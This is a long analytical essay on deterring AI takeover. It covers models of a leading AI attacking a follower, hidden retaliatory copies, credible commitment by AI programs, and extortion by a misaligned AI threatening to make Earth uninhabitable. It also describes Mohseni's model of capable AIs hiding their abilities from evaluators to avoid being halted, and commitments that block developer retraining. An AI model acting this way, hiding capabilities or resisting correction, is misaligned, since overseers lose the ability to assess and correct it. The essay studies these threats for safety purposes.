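Most compute is in a small number of very large sites, and the same model assumes that this will continue. Protective AIs could therefore lose much of their compute to a few strikes. If their chips were split evenly across 40 such sites, an aggressor could destroy nine-tenths of the chips by hitting 36 sites. With 4,000 small sites, it would have to find and hit 3,600. The model's author did not model a dispersed defender, but expected that an attack would drive states to spread out their AI projects and move them into hardened facilities.

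Spreading chips out makes it harder to train a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it matters much less for running copies of a finished model. This gives minimal deterrence an advantage that doesn't show up in a simple comparison of compute. A protective force that aims for superiority has to keep training the best models, which for now requires big, visible data centers, while a force that only has to retaliate can run finished models on scattered chips.

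### The lag-attack-defense model

All of this assumes that the protective AIs have had time to spread out and hide. In the lag-attack-defense model, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider a leading AI that attacks as soon as it can. They define an AI's takeoff as the time from its creation until it is free and able to plan an attack or a defense. The lag is the delay between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's. Both takeoffs last equally long, so their length doesn't affect the outcome. As stated earlier, the leader wins outright if its attack time is less than the lag plus the follower's defense time.

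Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as a normally distributed quantity. The table gives their two examples in full, with the mean followed by the standard deviation in each cell. They don't specify a unit of time.

| | Long lag, quick attack | Short lag, slow attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | 60 ± 3 | 15 ± 3 |
| Attack time | 6 ± 1 | 30 ± 3 |
| Defense time | 3 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 |
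| Chance that the leader wins | almost 100% | about 0.3% |

If the units are days, less than three weeks of additional lag in development would take the follower from almost certain survival to almost certain defeat. In the second example, the follower is ready 12 days before the attack on average. With a lag of 27 days, each side would have an even chance, and with a lag of 35 days, the leader would win about 97% of the time.

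Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also offer a cruder method that doesn't need exact times. The leader is sure to win if either the lag or the defense time is longer than the attack time. Someone who expects a lag of months, and attacks and defenses that take days, might put the chance that at least one of them is longer at 92%. By the attack threshold, deterring the leader would then require a threatened loss of at least 11.5 times its prize.

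The model rests on eight assumptions:

- The leader must either attack or pursue its other goals, and the follower must either defend itself or pursue its other goals.
- The leader attacks as soon as it can, and the follower defends as soon as it can.
- Both know which of them is ahead.
- There are only two AIs.
- An attack succeeds if the target has not completed its defense, and otherwise fails.
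- There is only one round.
- Neither knows what the other has decided to do.
- They cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then relax the first four assumptions. When the AIs weigh the consequences, the leader should still almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. If failure carries no penalty, any chance of success is enough to justify an attack. AIs that aren't sure who is ahead have more reason to defend themselves, since another AI may already be preparing an attack. Adding more AIs has a similar effect, because the leader has to beat every one of them. A reader who commented on *The Polarity Problem*, the draft that contains the model, expected greater realism to favor the leader instead, since the leader could use its information and resources in many ways besides a single attack.

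The all-or-nothing rule for attacks, which leaves the loser unable to retaliate, comes from cybersecurity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein had in mind a cyberattack that might destroy an AI completely. But they think an AI's attempt to disempower humanity would look much more like a conventional war.

### What if the follower only has to hide something?

Suppose the follower doesn't need a complete defense, only a small retaliatory force that the leader can't find. (Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't consider this case, so what it implies is an inference.) We can replace the defense time in their inequality with the time it takes to hide the force. The force is ready before the attack if

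lag + hiding time < attack time.

Copying a model to a few hidden machines could be much quicker than fixing every weakness in a network. In the first example, though, the leader attacks on day 6 and the follower can't act until day 60, so the follower would be 54 days late even if hiding took no time.

The force would have to exist before either AI completed its takeoff. People could set it up themselves or assign the job to an older, weaker protective AI. A hidden force prepared this way does not depend on who wins the race to build the most capable system, as long as the winner can't find it.

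A hidden force could also greatly reduce the threat needed for deterrence. In the earlier example, the leader had a 92% chance of winning. If the hidden force has an even chance of surviving the attack and retaliating, the leader's chance of escaping all retaliation falls to 46%, and the loss needed to deter it drops from 11.5 times the prize to about 0.85 times. The assumption of an even chance is weak, because an older system would be hiding from a much more capable one.

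### Does falling behind mean losing the second strike?

The finance scholar David Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the follower no such chance. In his model of the race to artificial general intelligence, S is the share of the prize left for the follower. A developer deploys its system as soon as the prize is worth more than

I/((1 − 2S)π),

where I is the cost of deploying the system and π is the chance that it turns out to be aligned. Tan sets S close to zero. If the follower kept a quarter of the prize, the prize would have to be twice as large before anyone deployed, and if it kept half, there would be no reason to race.

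So the race depends on S, and Tan doesn't derive its value. He bases it on the expectation that the first system will speed up progress in every field, including weapons, and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence. He also assumes, rather than derives, the absence of a second strike.

Adding a second strike changes the answer. Suppose that the follower has a chance r of inflicting a loss R on a leader that uses an aligned system to dominate it. With S at zero, the condition for deploying becomes

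prize > I/π + rR.

If I is 10 and π is 50%, the leader deploys once the prize is worth more than 20. An even chance of retaliation that costs it 100 raises this to 70. Unlike the shared ruin in Tan's model, retaliation is a loss that the leader can avoid by not trying to dominate, so its size matters. (This extension is an inference, and it leaves out what retaliating would cost the follower.)

The remaining question is a factual one about r, and the best evidence concerns states with nuclear weapons. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that AI could expose hidden launchers and stop retaliatory missiles, and adds that it could aim the attacker's own missiles more precisely. Such a disarming strike would require AI to make large space infrastructure much cheaper and to speed up military research. Wildeford expects that a state without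 the leading AI could harden its nuclear systems enough to keep a credible second strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises a related doubt about Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead, which seemed to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then intimidate China or disarm it at an acceptable cost.

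Pimpale's conditions suggest that the ability to launch a second strike would erode gradually rather than disappear as soon as a rival pulled ahead. The leader would have to design and build many satellites and interceptors, and others would see the satellites being launched. A cyberattack on nuclear command systems would need no such construction and could come without warning, so it is probably the quickest way to turn a lead in AI into a disarming strike.

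A country could fall behind economically without losing its ability to retaliate. RAND describes a "decisive economic advantage", in which better AI, wider use and reinvestment reinforce one another until other countries can no longer catch up. A country could become permanently poorer this way and still have working missiles, as North Korea does. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever wins the race. That advice would make little sense if a country that came second could not defend itself.

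Protective AIs are in a weaker position than these states. They have no submarines, and they may run on rented chips that the owner could turn off. Their most durable means of retaliation may be those that people already control and that don't depend on having the best AI, such as power supplies, chip factories and existing weapons. An aggressor would then have to disarm governments and companies as well as the protective AIs. But the protective AIs would also need those governments and companies to act when asked, even if doing so might seriously harm them.

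## Would the threat of retaliation be believed?

Suppose an aggressor AI has seized the data centers it wanted and now promises to leave everyone else alone. A power company could black out the aggressor's own sites, but this would also cut power to a nearby city and would not undo the seizure. The company's directors might reasonably decide to do nothing. If the aggressor could predict that decision, the threat of a blackout would not have deterred it. Hidden copies of a protective AI would face the same problem, even if they survived intact.

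### Why retaliate once the damage is done?

Game theorists solve such cases backward, starting from the last decision. Suppose people have lost 5 units of whatever they value in the attack and would lose another 3 by retaliating. They end up at −8 if they retaliate and −5 if they don't, so they don't retaliate, and an aggressor that has made the same calculation attacks.

One reason to retaliate anyway is to deter later attacks by others who are watching. Suppose letting the attack pass would raise the chance of another one from 20% to 60%, and the protective AIs would lose 10 in that attack. Retaliating then prevents an expected loss of 4, while the AIs lose only 3 by doing it. Protective AIs would often have this motive if they had many possible aggressors to deter. They would not have it if a single aggressor were about to take control permanently, because there would be no later attacks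 to deter.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave other answers in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). One was to give up the choice of whether to retaliate. The American garrison in West Berlin could not have held the city against the Soviet army, but a Soviet attack would have killed American soldiers, and no president could easily have ignored their deaths. Another was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government can make this threat even if nobody expects it to start a nuclear war on purpose, by taking steps in a crisis that make an accidental war more likely. If war would mean a loss of 100 for the opponent, a step that adds a 5% chance of war adds an expected loss of 5.

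States have also tried to decide before an attack whether they would retaliate. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which was meant to let a small crew in a bunker order a launch if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the crew had lost contact with the high command. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Both arrangements leave the final step to people, probably because a fully automatic system could start a war over a false alarm. The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret for years, so it couldn't deter an enemy who didn't know about it.

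### Could an AI bind itself more firmly?

A government's leaders can change their minds after promising to retaliate. An AI is a program, so an opponent who could read it might be able to check in advance what it would do.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a forum post from 2026, describes what bargaining might look like if AIs could do this. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, dispute some resource. Each commits to a program that will bargain for it, and bargaining begins once each knows the other's program. The programs can be conditional. For example, Alice's might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half and fight if they disagree. A protective AI's program could destroy twice what an attacker gained and do nothing to an AI that did not attack.

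The post suggests several ways to make such commitments checkable. For example, researchers might develop tools that show what an AI will do from its internal workings, or an AI might hand its decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular rule. The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that nobody has private information, so it helps predict the effects of credible commitments but gives little reason to think that AIs will be able to make them.

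Protective AIs could not safely show an aggressor their whole program, for the same reason they could not let it steal a copy. They might instead put the retaliation rule in a small separate program and show only that. They would then have to convince the aggressor that the small program controlled the weapons.

The aggressor might also refuse to learn of the protective AI's threats. In the post's model, Alice can close the channel through which she would learn of Bob's commitments, to show him that he can't influence her by making them. Carrying out a threat that the aggressor never saw would add to the damage without having deterred anything. But closing the channel is dangerous for the aggressor too, since the protective AI may already have committed to retaliate.

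Two firm commitments can also conflict. If Alice insists on 50% and Bob on 70%, they fight, though both would have preferred almost any deal. A reader of the post proposed a graduated rule instead. Each side claims 51%, destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then destroys another half a percentage point for each point its own share falls below 51%. If both follow the rule, each ends up with 47%, and the clash destroys 6% of the total instead of all of it. A threat to retaliate on this scale is more believable than a threat to destroy everything, because the side making it could bear the losses from carrying it out.

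A protective AI's commitment would have to hold against its own developers as well. If they can retrain it at any time, an aggressor can threaten them until they do. If they can't, they have given up a main way of correcting an AI that turns out to be disloyal. A rule that let developers change the retaliation program only after a month's delay might soften this conflict, since an aggressor could not then get a quick reprieve by frightening them. (These applications to protective AIs are inferences. The post concerns bargaining between AIs in general.)

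### What if the aggressor holds people hostage?

A protective AI cares what happens to people, so an aggressor can discourage it from retaliating by threatening them. In the example above, retaliation had a benefit of 4 and did harm of 3. If the aggressor controls a city's water supply and would shut it off in response, the harm might rise to 8, and the protective AI would do better not to retaliate. The aggressor would then have defeated the deterrent without destroying any chips or finding any hidden copies.

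An aggressor could also use hostages to demand more resources than it already has. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2019), examined the assumption behind the proportional standard, that humans can gain influence as effectively as a misaligned AI with similar resources. Humans can't threaten to destroy everything to the same effect, because they need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, while an AI might need only chips and power. Suppose a misaligned AI with 1% of the world's compute could make the planet uninhabitable, and people thought there was a 10% chance that it would do so if they refused its demands. Handing over anything less than a tenth of what they had would look better than refusing, so the AI could extort up to ten times its share of the world's compute.

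But the AI's threat has the same weakness as any other. Once people have refused, making the planet uninhabitable gains the AI nothing, and it would probably lose its own data centers and suppliers. People should therefore take the threat more seriously if the AI expects them to shut it down anyway, or if it has its own factories and power stations and could carry on without people. People who give in can also expect further demands, from this AI and from others. A protective AI that had visibly committed itself to refusing would make extortion less attractive, but the consequences would be terrible if someone tried it anyway.

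Human enemies often limit the harm they do by settling on lines that both sides recognize. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, takes this point from Schelling and doubts that it will carry over. The paper illustrates the choice between limited and total war with a small game:

| Your choice | The other side fights a limited war | The other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Limited war | You get 0.4 | You get 0 |
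| Total war | You get 0.3 | You get 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but holding back is the better choice for either side only if the other is more likely than not to do the same. Coastlines, cities and the distinction between soldiers and civilians have helped human enemies form that expectation. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so humans may have nothing equivalent to spare in return if it spares human lives. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems physical territory, partly to create this kind of similarity between them and humans.

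Protective AIs and aggressor AIs would at least both have data centers. A rule of attacking only chips might be clear enough for both sides to recognize, and it would give protective AIs a threat that they could carry out without killing anyone. It would not help much if hospitals and water systems ran on the same chips. Keeping the two apart would make retaliation more believable without adding any weapons. (This too is an inference. Goldstein writes about war between AIs and humanity.)

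### How would each side know the other's strength?

Even a sincere threat can fail if the aggressor misjudges its chances of winning. For example, two sides might dispute a pot of resources when a war would destroy a fifth of it. If each thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, each expects to get 40% of the pot by fighting, and they can easily find a peaceful split that both prefer. If each thinks it has a 65% chance, each expects 52%, and no split gives both of them that much.

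Overconfidence has a similar effect on the attack threshold. If an aggressor thinks it has an 80% chance of preventing retaliation when the true chance is 50%, the loss needed to deter it is four times as large as if it knew the true chance.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect bad estimates. Developers measure AI ability with tests, and nobody knows how to turn a test score into a chance of winning a war. AIs and humans have never fought one, so there is no record to learn from, and the fighting might happen mostly on computer networks, where chemical and biological weapons would be useless. AI systems also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations and make decisions far faster than people do. Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about the odds, not just be uncertain about them, because AIs and humans will analyze evidence differently and many people will assume that AIs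 will always be docile. Each side would also have an incentive to bluff, and bluffing works better when so little is known.

Some of these problems should be smaller between two AIs, which might run at similar speeds and analyze evidence in similar ways. But minimal deterrence adds another problem, because a small force survives by hiding and an aggressor can't see how strong a hidden force is. A submarine fleet has the same problem, but its owner can test missiles in public and show visitors a submarine in port. A protective AI would need a comparable way to demonstrate its strength without leading the aggressor to its copies.

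Testing might not reveal an AI's strength either. Mohseni models an AI that can pay a cost to look less capable than it is. Humans would halt a highly capable AI if they recognized one, because the risk that it is misaligned outweighs the benefit if it is aligned. A halted AI gets nothing. A capable AI therefore hides its ability if doing so costs less than

(1 − η)V,

where V is what it gains by continuing and η is the chance that evaluators catch it. If V is 10 and evaluators catch half of those that hide, any disguise that costs less than 5 is worth it. An aligned AI hides too, provided it values continuing, so finding that an AI has hidden its strength tells people nothing about whether it is misaligned.

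The result holds only if capable AIs are not too common, since otherwise humans would halt even the AIs that looked weak. Suppose letting an AI continue is worth 1 to humans if it is weak, 2 if it is capable and aligned, and −10 if it is capable and misaligned, and that three in ten capable AIs are misaligned. Letting an AI continue when they know it is capable is then worth −1.6 on average, so humans halt it. With the same detection rate, the result holds as long as no more than about 56% of AIs are capable.

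If developers halted any AI that seemed too capable, protective AIs would want aggressors to know how capable they were, but not their own developers. A public demonstration would inform both. Mohseni recommends that people not decide whether to halt an AI based on capability alone, and this conflict is another reason for that advice.

### When the ability to prove strength backfires

Protective AIs might end up worse off if they solved this problem and could prove their strength whenever they liked. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, study an AI that wants to help a defender but can only speak in public. In one example, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker, who doesn't know which, chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The table shows what each side gets from each choice.

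| Attacker's choice | Attacker gets, if the defender is strong | Attacker gets, if the defender is weak | Strong defender gets | Weak defender gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack | −2 | 3 | 0 | −10 |
| Minor attack | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No attack | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Without the AI, the attacker has to compare average payoffs, which are (−2 + 3)/2 = 0.5 for a major attack, 1.5 for a minor one, and 1 for no attack. The attacker chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2 whether strong or weak.

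Now the AI can prove that a strong defender is strong. Whenever it does, the attacker doesn't attack, and the defender gets 3. But the attacker knows that the AI would always prove a strong defender's strength, so it takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. A weak defender therefore gets −10. The defender's average payoff is (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5, down from 2.

The AI could avoid this by committing in advance to say nothing. Otherwise, it will always be tempted to speak when the news is good. A protective AI that could prove its own strength would be both adviser and defender, and would face the same temptation.

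The even odds matter a good deal. If the attacker thinks there is less than a one-in-four chance that the defender is strong, it launches a major attack anyway, and proof can only help. Above that level, being able to prove strength lowers the defender's average payoff. An unreliable proof can be better than a perfect one. At even odds, suppose a strong defender manages to prove its strength only half the time. Silence then leaves a one-in-three chance that the defender is strong, which is enough to make the attacker settle for a minor attack, and the defender's average payoff rises to 2.25. (Mattsson and colleagues work out only the case of even odds and perfect proof.)

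All these numbers come from an invented game, and other numbers would give different results. But a small protective force that was sometimes weak, perhaps while moving its copies or replacing its software, would have good reason never to make a habit of proving its strength.

### Threatening sabotage in advance

The most fully developed proposal for deterrence in AI concerns states, and it avoids part of the credibility problem because they would act before an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance, or risk losing control of a superintelligent system. It would threaten to sabotage the rival's project before either could happen. Each side would expect sabotage and so refrain from the most dangerous kinds of development. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM,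 after mutual assured destruction.

A state might escalate its sabotage gradually, first secretly interfering with the training of a rival's model, then launching open cyberattacks, and then bombing data centers. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney adds more extreme steps, including assassinating leading researchers and setting off nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to wreck electronics across a continent.

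A state has a reason to carry out a threat of sabotage because sabotage can still stop the AI project it fears, whereas destroying a city in revenge brings nobody back. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, make this distinction in reply to critics who compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. They describe MAIM as preemption, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, and say that it requires neither a surviving second strike nor proof of who carried out the sabotage.

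In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors halting the development of superhuman AI, lists seven conditions for deterrence. Three of them concern the red line, the act that would trigger a response. Anyone taking the unwanted action must have to cross the line, and the other side must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. The MAIM proposal's main example is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help. MIRI objects that AI systems take over such research gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. A model trained to be good at programming will also be good at AI research, whatever its makers intended.

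The proposal suggests that states use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to see the activity it is threatening to punish. It could threaten unrelated targets instead, but that is much closer to ordinary blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines need not be precise. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that limit by taking down the American power grid. States could also keep discussing what alarms them, and small acts of sabotage would show that someone had crossed a line. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to react.

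The power grid is a weak comparison for AI research. Everyone would notice if the grid failed, even if nobody had said how much damage would bring retaliation, but no comparable event marks the point at which AI research becomes too dangerous. Small acts of sabotage are a better answer because they let a state show its concern without being certain that the research has reached that point.

The critics also doubt that sabotage would work. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. Developers who discover sabotage in a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. In the war games that MIRI's essay draws on, the United States and China often slowed each other's AI projects through sabotage, but sabotage had not stopped AI development in any game MIRI's writer had seen. In the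 compute strike model described earlier, strikes also caused delays of a few years at most. MIRI argues that if sabotage only delays a rival that expects to dominate the world, the threat would have to expand to attacks on targets other than AI. These would be punishment after all, with a much higher risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that AI projects are vulnerable. The largest data centers are too big and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have weak security, and states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also argue that a rival determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, which would slow it down even if nobody attacked. This is a fair defense of MAIM as a way to gain time, but it doesn't show that the rival would be deterred.

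A state might also fear the response to its own sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. In his own review, Delaney puts a 70% chance on China expecting to be disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence, a 60% chance on China then delaying American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance on the United States then backing down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The three numbers are personal judgments, and raising each to 80% would double the result.

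### What changes when the target is an AI?

Protective AIs could adopt the same approach by threatening to sabotage preparations for an attack, so that they never had to decide whether to avenge one. The difficulties would be somewhat different. (None of the MAIM literature discussed here considers AIs deterring other AIs, so what follows is inference.)

One objection to MAIM is weaker when the target is an AI rather than a state. Researchers at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state may gain nothing by giving in, because halting its AI program leaves it about as badly off as losing the program to sabotage. But an AI that gives up its preparations could keep its compute and go on trading, whereas it might lose everything if it carried on. This difference deters the AI, and protective AIs could widen it by treating cooperative AIs well.

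A suitable red line might also be easier to find. MIRI recommends moving the line to things outsiders can watch, such as chip factories and large concentrations of compute. People could forbid AI systems from running copies of themselves on unregistered machines or buying chips through hidden companies. An AI might have innocent reasons for wanting a backup, but fewer for concealing one after a public ban.

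On the other hand, an AI can hide its own abilities and plans, whereas a foreign government hides a data center. If an AI were sabotaged for crossing a capability threshold however it behaved, even an aligned AI would have the motive for concealment that Mohseni describes. Gradual escalation would also have to keep up with the target. After a small act of sabotage, a targeted government may take weeks to decide what to do, while a targeted AI could use those weeks to spread.

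An AI with no nuclear weapons would be less dangerous to provoke than China or the United States, but its data centers would be in some country. If that country's government agreed to shut the AI down, protective AIs might need only a court order and a way to cut the power. If it refused, sabotaging the data centers would be an attack on a state, with all the risks that Wildeford and Delaney describe.

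### Who carried out the attack?

A defender can only punish an attack if it knows who was responsible. In RAND's exercise on a rogue-AI cyberattack, Smith and colleagues found that identifying the attacker was a central need. Participants wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else.

An aggressor AI could exploit the difficulty of identifying an attacker. Wildeford and Delaney point out that an advanced AI might imitate another country's coding style and communication patterns, and that a swarm of AIs with no clear operator might leave nobody to punish.

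Mistakes about who attacked weaken deterrence because a guilty AI may escape punishment and an innocent one may be punished. Suppose an attack is likely to happen whatever one particular AI does. If that AI attacks, protective AIs will identify it 60% of the time. If another AI attacks, they will wrongly blame this one 20% of the time. Attacking therefore raises its chance of punishment by only 40 percentage points, so the threat deters it no more than a punishment 40% as severe that always fell on the attacker.

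Protective AIs that sabotage preparations for an attack don't have to trace a past one, but they still have to find out which AI is preparing. Attacks that reveal their source are also easier to punish. An aggressor that seizes a data center and runs its own copies there has largely identified itself. Minimal deterrence should therefore work better against this kind of theft than against wrecking a rival's chips from a distance, which can be done anonymously.

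Many participants in the RAND exercise thought current capabilities would be inadequate, and that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had spread as far as the one in the scenario. They wanted faster analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan prepared before any crisis. An aggressor would have more reason to believe a threat of retaliation if governments had already planned and rehearsed it than if they would have to agree on it after the attack.

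## Do protective AIs need most of the world's resources?

If people and the AIs loyal to them held nearly all of the world's resources and used them well, they might not have to threaten an aggressor, because they could keep nearly all of those resources just by competing for them. This reasoning underlies the strategy-stealing assumption and the proportional standard, under which protective AIs need roughly the share of the world's resources that people want to keep.

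### Ninety-nine copies of one plan

Christiano imagines that a misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and that humans with aligned AIs control the other 99%. The misaligned AI finds a good plan for gaining influence over the long-run future. The humans divide into 99 groups with 1% of the resources each, and every group follows an equivalent plan. All hundred players have equal resources and equally good plans, so each should expect 1% of the influence, and the humans together should expect 99%.

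The aligned AIs could copy the misaligned one in this sense without spying on it. They would search for plans by the same methods and find plans that were just as good. But the misaligned AI may know exactly what it wants while people are still working that out, so people would aim for "flexible" influence, such as money or compute, that will be useful whatever they decide. Christiano thinks this makes little difference to most plans for gathering resources, because the money just goes into a different bank account.

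He took the argument from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In Taylor's games, players choose their actions at the same time and then divide a fixed total under rules that treat everyone alike. Suppose ten AIs play, nine loyal and one misaligned. However the misaligned AI picks its action, each loyal AI can use the same method. All ten then expect equal shares, so the loyal AIs together expect nine-tenths of the total. They don't have to know which actions will work, because a bad method would hurt the misaligned AI just as much.

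A minority can't copy a majority's strategy in the same way. Suppose everyone names a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who name the most popular number share the total. Nine allied AIs secretly agree on a random number. The tenth AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of naming it too, and would then get only a tenth of the total, so its expected share is one ten-thousandth. Even if it understands the strategy perfectly, it can't copy it, because the strategy depends on there being nine allies. Christiano gives a more ordinary example, in which someone who works mainly with people who share their values gains more from doing so if those values are common.

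Taylor doubted that a large alliance could keep such a secret, since a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. The proof for majorities avoids this problem because the nine loyal AIs don't need to share a secret.

The guarantee is exactly proportional only for shares of a half, two-thirds, three-quarters and so on. Readers of Taylor's post found games in which a majority whose share falls between two of these values gets less than that share. In one, five players start with a token each and choose red or blue. Everyone in the larger group gives up their token, and the smaller group divides those tokens equally. If two allies choose different colors, the other three players can get at most half the tokens, although they make up 60% of the players. A bare majority may therefore be guaranteed little more than half, while a group with a nine-tenths share is still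 guaranteed that full share.

### What a fixed total leaves out

Under this argument, an aggressor with a tenth of the world's resources gets about a tenth of the influence, as long as the people and AIs holding the rest compete as well as it does. Nobody has to defeat or disarm the aggressor, so the protective side needs less than superiority if people can accept losing a tenth of the influence. But the protective side needs far more than minimal deterrence, because a force with a hundredth of the world's compute could expect at most a hundredth of the influence, and the number game shows that a small group can't be sure of getting even that.

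This doesn't count against minimal deterrence, because nobody in Taylor's games can destroy anything. The total is fixed, so one player's loss is another's gain. Deterrence by punishment works only if a fight would leave both sides with less than they could have had in peace. The games therefore describe peaceful competition for resources better than war. Neither Taylor nor Christiano discusses minimal deterrence, so this argument is an inference.

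They also leave out the advantage of striking first. One reader of Christiano's essay imagined two equally fast cowboys in a duel. One plans to copy the other's strategy, which is to shoot first, and is dead before he can do it. Another reader replied that the assumption is only that an equally good strategy exists, not that it is wise to wait and copy the opponent. That is right by definition, but it doesn't help people who don't know they have an opponent. The first reader guessed that a hidden group with as little as 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of victory with today's technology, because attack is so much easier than defense. If that guess is even roughly right, holding 99% of the world's resources won't protect people unless they spend some of them on detecting and surviving an attack.

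### Where copying breaks down

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is a failure of alignment. If every very capable AI ends up wanting to make paperclips, building one helps only people who want paperclips. Misalignment also makes the 99% starting point hard to reach, because people who deploy AIs they can't align would probably lose most of their resources to those AIs before any contest between loyal and disloyal systems began.

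Partial success at alignment might not be enough. In comments on the essay, Wei Dai argued that an AI built to follow its users' near-term wishes can't match one that plans freely for the distant future. He compared the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman program. The player may know that the program is taking better positions but can't respond without letting another program choose every move. Christiano answered that if users expect a rival's resources to be more useful, they will want their own AI to gather the same ones, and that an aligned AI would do so. That seems right when people can recognize a valuable resource once someone points it out. But protective AIs that needed human approval for each step in a fast conflict would, like the chess player, be unable to respond effectively.

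Misaligned AIs might also coordinate better than people do. Their goals may be easy to write down, so several of them could agree on an explicit compromise and pursue it together. People with vaguer values have to set up institutions to manage shared resources, and those institutions waste effort. If better coordination made each unit of resources twice as effective, misaligned AIs with a tenth of the resources would have about 18% of the influence, and those with a third would have half. Christiano doesn't expect this to be a big problem, because he thinks people have reasonably good ways to govern shared resources. Dai was less sure that people would coordinate well, even in the long run.

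Recklessness worries Christiano less. An AI that doesn't mind a small chance of destroying the world can use productive but dangerous methods that cautious people can't. But he thinks it is much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident, so deliberate attacks are the larger danger even though few people want to carry one out. He adds that new technology could change this and that he could easily be wrong already. Dai pointed out that some people do want to kill everyone, and Christiano agreed that they have an advantage too. They may be the worst case for security because they don't care how much influence they have afterwards, so a rule that limits them to a proportional share gives no protection.

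Spending on goals other than influence is the easiest failure to quantify. People want to enjoy some of their resources now, while a misaligned AI might put everything it has into future influence. The table assumes that influence depends only on how much each side spends to gain it, and that the AI spends everything it has.

| People's share of resources | Their influence if they spend all of it on influence | If they spend half | If they spend a tenth |
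|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 91% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 9% |

If people held nine-tenths of the world's resources but spent only a tenth of their share on gaining influence, they would end up with less than half the influence, provided an AI with the remaining tenth spent nearly all of it on influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage for the AI, which a majority might take back by taxing those who save. He also expects that people can satisfy most of their present wants while defending themselves and acquiring resources, though he isn't confident.

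Some of the other failures on Christiano's list are attacks on people themselves. A misaligned AI could take hostages or change what people want. If a protective AI does whatever its owner asks, an aggressor that can persuade the owner doesn't have to defeat the AI. People could avoid this by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings, but Christiano doubts that many would accept living that way.

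He concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to use as a starting point. At least two readers thought his own list of the ways it fails showed that it was mostly false. Either way, most of these failures favor the misaligned side. Giving protective AIs the same share of resources that people want to keep is therefore closer to a minimum than to a safe target, unless the majority can do better than copying the other side's strategy.

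### Stopping a minority instead of copying it

Christiano writes that, in practice, "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad". Most people who obey the law protect their property by paying for police, rather than by stealing as skillfully as thieves do. Policing is much closer to superiority than to proportional competition, because it takes a force that can overpower offenders.

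Mohseni models what such policing has to achieve when AIs compete to grow. Aligned AIs leave people a share of the resources, misaligned AIs leave them nothing, and each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. Without policing, the misaligned AIs eventually win even if they start with very little. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI that keeps everything doubles its resources each year, while one that gives people 30% grows by 70%. Misaligned AIs that start with 1% of the resources would then catch up with aligned AIs that start with 99% in about 28 years. Spending on other ends creates the same problem, but here the misaligned AIs' advantage grows every year because the aligned AIs keep giving resources to people.

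Mohseni also considers several AIs that care about people to different degrees and that nobody sanctions. If one AI with some resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls to the amount that would leave them only as well off as before AI, or lower, even if most of the AIs are generous. The less generous AI keeps more and grows faster, until the others no longer have enough to give.

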